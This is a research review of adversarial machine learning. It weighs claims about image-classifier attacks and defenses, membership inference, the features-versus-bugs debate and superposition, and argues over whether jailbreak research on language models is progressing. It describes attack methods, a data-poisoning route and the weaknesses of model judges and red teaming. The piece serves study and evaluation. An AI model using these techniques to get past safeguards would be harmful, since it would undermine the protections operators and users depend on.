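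The result of a membership inference test depends on the control group. The arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues held out also became more likely under the new model, because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a paper into the training data. Testing more documents doesn't remove it, because it affects all of them. To prove that a company had trained on its books, a publisher would therefore need similar books that the company certainly had not used.

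## What the cases share, and what the attacks taught

Most of the claims in these cases looked weaker after other people tested them. This was true of attack papers as well as defense papers. The exceptions are randomized smoothing and the best-known version of adversarial training.

| Case | Claim | Cost to produce | How others can check it | What later tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken image defenses | No allowed change fools the model on a stated share of images | Training a network and attacking it | Design a new attack for each defense | Attacks succeeded against 7 of 9 defenses from ICLR 2018 |
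| Adversarial training | The same | About 1,100 times the computing of a small attack, or far more | Run many strong attacks | Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 44.0% in the best-known case |
| Randomized smoothing | No change within a stated radius alters the answer | 15 seconds to certify one small image | Check the proof and repeat the sampling | The guarantee holds, but the radius is small |
| Road sign attacks | An altered sign makes a car's software miss or misread it | Printing, filming and road tests | Drive past the sign | 2 of 30 combinations worked on commercial cars |
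| Text attacks | A few new words change the model's answer but not the meaning | As few as 27 queries per text | Run the model and ask people about the meaning | Success fell from 85–95% to 5–15% under stricter limits |
| Transfer attacks | A new method fools unseen models more often than older ones do | Very little computing per variant | Rerun old and new attacks on equal terms | Some gains disappeared and others were large |
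| Membership inference | Scores differ because the model trained on some of the texts | Little, unless the attack needs reference models | Compare matched groups of texts | Most attacks did little better than guessing |

Single demonstrations, such as the car that misread a printed sign, also held up. Most of the claims that failed depended on a comparison the researchers had set up themselves. Defenders chose the attacks for their own tests, and the inventors of transfer attacks chose the settings for rival methods. Researchers studying text decided how much a replacement word could differ from the original, and those studying membership inference picked the non-members. Who set up the test is a better guide to how long a paper's results will last than whether the paper is about an attack or a defense.

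### Which explanations fit

The contrast between existential and universal claims explains the broken image defenses well, and also the failures in membership inference, where the attackers had to support the universal claim. It can't be the whole explanation, since some universal claims succeed. Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compare the field with cipher design. By his account, cryptographers needed less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect", while machine learning researchers, after more than six years, were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. Nobody has proved AES secure, and confidence in it comes largely from years of failed attacks, so a universal claim can earn trust without a proof.

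The explanation that defenses need more computing than attacks fits the defenses that lasted. But many of the broken defenses needed little computing, and some attacks, such as the strongest one for membership inference, need a lot. Zhang adds a difficulty that computing figures don't include, which is that a university group can show that a system fails, but perhaps only the manufacturer can fix it. Defenses can also interfere with each other. Protecting a model against one threat can weaken its privacy or its security against another, so defenders have more side effects to test for.

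Reviewers' ideas about novelty could help explain why the road sign papers and the many variants of transfer attacks were published. Each new language model or interface also gives researchers another target, as Zhang notes. Standards of evidence may also differ between attacks and defenses. In federated learning, for example, some attackers try to reconstruct private data from the updates each device sends. These attacks often look strongest when an update comes from a single training example, but people expect a defense to work in broader and more realistic conditions.

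But reviewers don't welcome every attack paper. Carlini (2022) recalls in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* that the European counterpart of IEEE S&P rejected his and Wagner's 2016 attack paper for "limited novelty" and "no real insights". The paper later appeared at IEEE S&P itself, and within five years it was, by his count, the sixth most cited paper from any computer security conference. One rejection can't establish what reviewers generally prefer, but it shows that they can reject an attack paper as not novel when its method is simple, even if the method turns out to be very useful.

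### Whether attacks have to come first

Researchers may need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, so it could be healthy for attack papers to outnumber defense papers. Zhang treats this as a serious objection to the call for more defense research. Defenses designed too early may be weak or misleading, and a certified defense depends on earlier attacks to show which changes are worth ruling out. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people believed, as one review found for attacks on federated learning.

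Zhang replies that researchers have spent years on adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction (stealing a copy of a model). In those areas, another attack may be worth less than a better defense. Also, if attack papers outnumbered defense papers because the field was young, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened during the years of fastest growth. Zhang accepts that some newer areas may still need mostly attack research.

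The reply works for image classifiers, where one more transfer attack usually reveals little. It works less well for membership inference on language models, where researchers had written many papers and still didn't know how serious the threat was. But they wouldn't have learned this from more papers with the same flawed tests, so the case doesn't support the objection either. The argument from timing is weak because researchers kept moving on to new kinds of model, so a widening gap could come from several early stages, one after another.

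Zhang also considers the view that the shortage is in engineering. Existing defenses may slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware, so that few organizations use them. Companies may also protect their models in ways they never publish. Zhang cites a review whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction. This shows how little outsiders know about such defenses, but not how many exist.

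The sign memory in some commercial cars is a better example of unpublished protection. It makes it harder for attacks to hide a sign from the car, and researchers discovered it only by testing the cars. The manufacturers may not have intended it as a defense. Unpublished protection can't explain the image defenses, because researchers published plenty of those and most failed.

Zhang answers that other researchers can't examine or build on private protections, so difficulties with deployment are a further reason to reward public defense work. This is a good argument for openness, but Zhang leaves the question of how to reward that work to future research.

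### Four tests of an attack paper

An attack paper with a high success rate may still teach very little. We can reasonably say that it advanced understanding if it did at least one of these things:

- It explained why models fail.
- It changed how researchers test later work.
- Its attack worked on a system that people actually use.
- It helped someone build a defense that works.

The papers that broke image defenses did the most to change testing, because they helped make adaptive attacks a routine part of defense papers. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack had made this easier. According to Carlini, researchers at the time were inventing elaborate attacks that fooled undefended networks but were very hard to adapt to a defended one. Some researchers never defined how small a change had to be, and many didn't compare their attack with earlier ones. He and Wagner based their attack on gradient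 descent, the standard method for training networks, and compared it with the alternatives.

Carlini now thinks their attack was too complicated. Its several refinements, each worth about 5%, made it slow and hard to understand. PGD left most of them out and became the standard. Many transfer attacks similarly add one more refinement for a gain of about 5%.

Attacks on systems that people use have had mixed results. Road sign attacks failed on all but one of the commercial cars, while transfer attacks did much better on Google Cloud Vision. The attacks that broke image defenses targeted research models, not systems in use. In his slides, Carlini asks who the adversary is supposed to be in much of this research, and calls for more attacks and defenses on practical systems.

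The one-step sign attack led most directly to a defense, adversarial training. The attacks on ICLR defenses mainly showed defenders which ideas to abandon. The flawed membership attacks did harm because other researchers used the same datasets to judge whether defenses worked.

Few attack papers explained why models fail. Hidden gradients explain why certain defenses had seemed to work, but not why an ordinary network is so easy to fool. The most influential answer came from a paper that needed attacks for its experiments. It would probably count as "other" under Zhang's definitions, because its main contribution is neither an attack nor a defense.

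### Learning from mislabeled images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people can't see. These patterns help a network classify ordinary images, but a tiny change to an image can reverse them. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as accidents, caused by the huge number of possible images or by quirks of the training data.

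They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if

E [ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that, on average, it points towards the right answer. It is robustly useful if

E [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0,

so that it still points the right way after an attacker has done their worst. Take a feature that equals +1 on every dog and −1 on every cat. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, it stays at 0.9 or more on dogs and is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 2, they can turn a dog's +1 into −1. The feature is then useful but non-robust, although it identifies every unaltered image correctly. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds.

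To test whether non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly until an ordinary network confidently classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this for every photograph in the set. In one version they chose the new labels at random. In another they gave all the photographs in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might become cats and all cats something else.

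They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is lower than the 63.3% but is stronger evidence, because if the new network had learned what people see in the pictures, it would have called real dogs cats and got almost everything wrong. It recognized many real cats correctly, so the tiny changes that made dogs look like cats to the first network must have contained something that real cats have too.

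In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They made a new version of each training image by starting from an unrelated image and altering it until an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original. A network trained on these new images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and somewhat robust. When they used an ordinary network to guide the alterations instead, the network trained on the resulting images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

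This account also explains why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one network will often fool the other. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels, transfer attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures. The account may also help explain why robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, since adversarial training discourages a network from using some of the information in them.

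### Bugs as well as features

The title of the paper goes further than its evidence. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no features that another network can learn from. When an attack tries to make a dog look like an airplane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such clues, Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others continued to give the right answer. He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels on CIFAR-10, moving every label to the next class:

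| | Standard attack (PGD) | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, by the true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, by the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's images, the new network learned the visible content and attached the wrong names to it, as a person would. Even with PGD images, it relied more on what people see than on the hidden patterns. The balance depends on the kind of attack, however. These figures are for L∞ changes. With L2 changes, PGD gave 33.2% by the true labels and 27.3% by the shifted ones.

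Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples where he thought no non-robust features could exist. He used images that were almost entirely black or white and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.9. But a large network that had memorized the wrong labels changed its prediction on nearly every image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust classifier.

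Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data alone causes them. They meant that removing the bugs wouldn't be enough. They also welcomed the finding that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, because it fits their explanation of why other examples do both. The reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than many readers would take from the original paper's title.

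Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a problem with the random labels. A small change to an image can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network might learn from that. Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten robust features. With the randomly labeled images, it reached 23.5% accuracy, so robust features could account for a fair part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet result.) With fixed wrong labels, the same classifier scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so he found no sign that robust features contributed to the 43.7%.

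Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned what "useful" means in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, pointing out that a meaningless pattern can predict a label, as a planted backdoor does. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that used only the images, for example by having a network fill in missing patches. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. In the worst of the four cases, the fraction was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks had the same design.

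Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it, because these features still help a network trained with labels classify real photographs.

The work of Ilyas and colleagues did much to explain why models fail, but it hasn't led to a strong defense. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a robust version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 12.37%, even at half the usual perturbation bound. A new attack was easier to find. Nakkiran showed that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues implies a way to poison training data. An attacker who imperceptibly altered every training image but left the labels correct could make the trained network give a chosen wrong answer 43.7% of the time.

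### Features that share space

Ilyas and colleagues described patterns in the data. More recent work looks inside the network to find out why small changes to an image have such large effects. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others.

On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so their overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many of them together. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 50 unrelated features and picks up a tenth of the activity of each. Activating each of the 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, to the cat feature. The sign attack on handwritten digits worked the same way, by adding up the effects of hundreds of tiny changes.

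In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For real image classifiers, they had only indirect evidence. A tool for separating overlapping features described robust networks more accurately, which suggests less overlap. They couldn't directly change the superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes the vulnerability there. They suggest that a new network could learn from the mislabeled images because the attack had activated overlapping combinations of useful features.

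Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In small networks, they calculated the best change to the input from how the features overlapped. Without that calculation, PGD found nearly the same change, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. As separately trained networks arranged their features more alike, the attack transfer rate between them rose from 5% to 98%. They present superposition as a sufficient cause but don't claim it is the only one.

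These accounts may fit together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In an artificial dataset whose features were marked in advance as robust or non-robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps Nakkiran's distinction and separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the blind spots of one network.

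All of this work uses attacks as tools, and most of it uses PGD, which came from a defense paper. The experiments needed a reliable attack, and a success rate a few points higher would have added little.

### Whether research on language models is making progress

Experiments like these depend on a precise definition of failure. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026, first posted in 2025), Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that research on language models mostly lacks such a definition. (Jie Zhang is not the Zhang who counted the papers.) They warn that the field could spend another decade without meaningful progress, because its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

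In an attack on an image classifier, the attacker may change each pixel by up to a stated amount and succeeds if the model mislabels the image. A jailbreak attacker may write any prompt and wants "harmful" text, which has no formal definition. Some attackers are also allowed to retrain the model. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a successful attack. For example, a model that obeys an instruction to repeat a harmful sentence has produced harmful text, but this reveals no interesting weakness.

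Without a definition, a defender can't prove anything, and testing is also harder. Text comes in separate words, so an attacker can't make the small, gradual changes that gradient methods need. In the work that Rando and colleagues cite, human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. A defense that survives an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that survives PGD.

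Many researchers use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge may count a harmless answer as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies often change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

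Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, including the view that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned from artificial exercises to real security. They answer this only indirectly, by asking authors to say which of two purposes a paper serves. A paper about real security can show that a serious failure is possible even if nobody can measure it precisely. A paper meant to advance science should study a narrow problem with a formal definition, such as small changes to pixels. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve these narrow problems, there is little hope for the broader ones.

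Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that someone can ask for it through a series of harmless-looking questions. Some researchers hope to detect dangerous behavior from a model's internal signals, but similar detectors for images failed against later attacks.

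Some companies surround a model with filters and other safeguards, which may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they object that a complicated, secret system is hard for outsiders to test, so it may seem safe only because nobody has examined it properly.

Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may be failing more often, but say that determined attackers still get harmful answers from most models. As models become more capable, a rare success could do more damage.

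Their replies are convincing about measurement but less so about the value of protection. A safeguard that stops most attackers can be valuable even if an expert gets through, as Eykholt and colleagues argued about image defenses. "Not making any progress" is also too strong if researchers have learned how to test their claims. In his 2022 slides, Carlini said the field had "obviously not" made zero progress, citing better evaluation and certified robustness on ImageNet.

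Membership inference both supports and weakens the case made by Rando and colleagues. They note that a model could know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and Wikipedia without training on the book, so it is unclear what counts as a member. They also say that retraining a large generative model without a particular text, for comparison, is impractical. Banaei and colleagues have since made such a comparison by repeating only a late stage of training. Their model was far smaller than the leading ones, but their experiment was the narrow, controlled kind that Rando and colleagues recommend.

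No one appears to have published a direct reply to their paper, though other work from 2025 and 2026 shares many of its concerns. *The Attacker Moves Second* says that language-model defenses are tested worse than image defenses were a decade earlier. The subtitle of *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) says that language-model judges "fail to reliably measure adversarial robustness". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more hopeful about defenses. It treats lowering attack success rates as the main task and recommends larger-scale adversarial training and new algorithms. But it reports that red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the attackers' skill and regularly misses failures before release.
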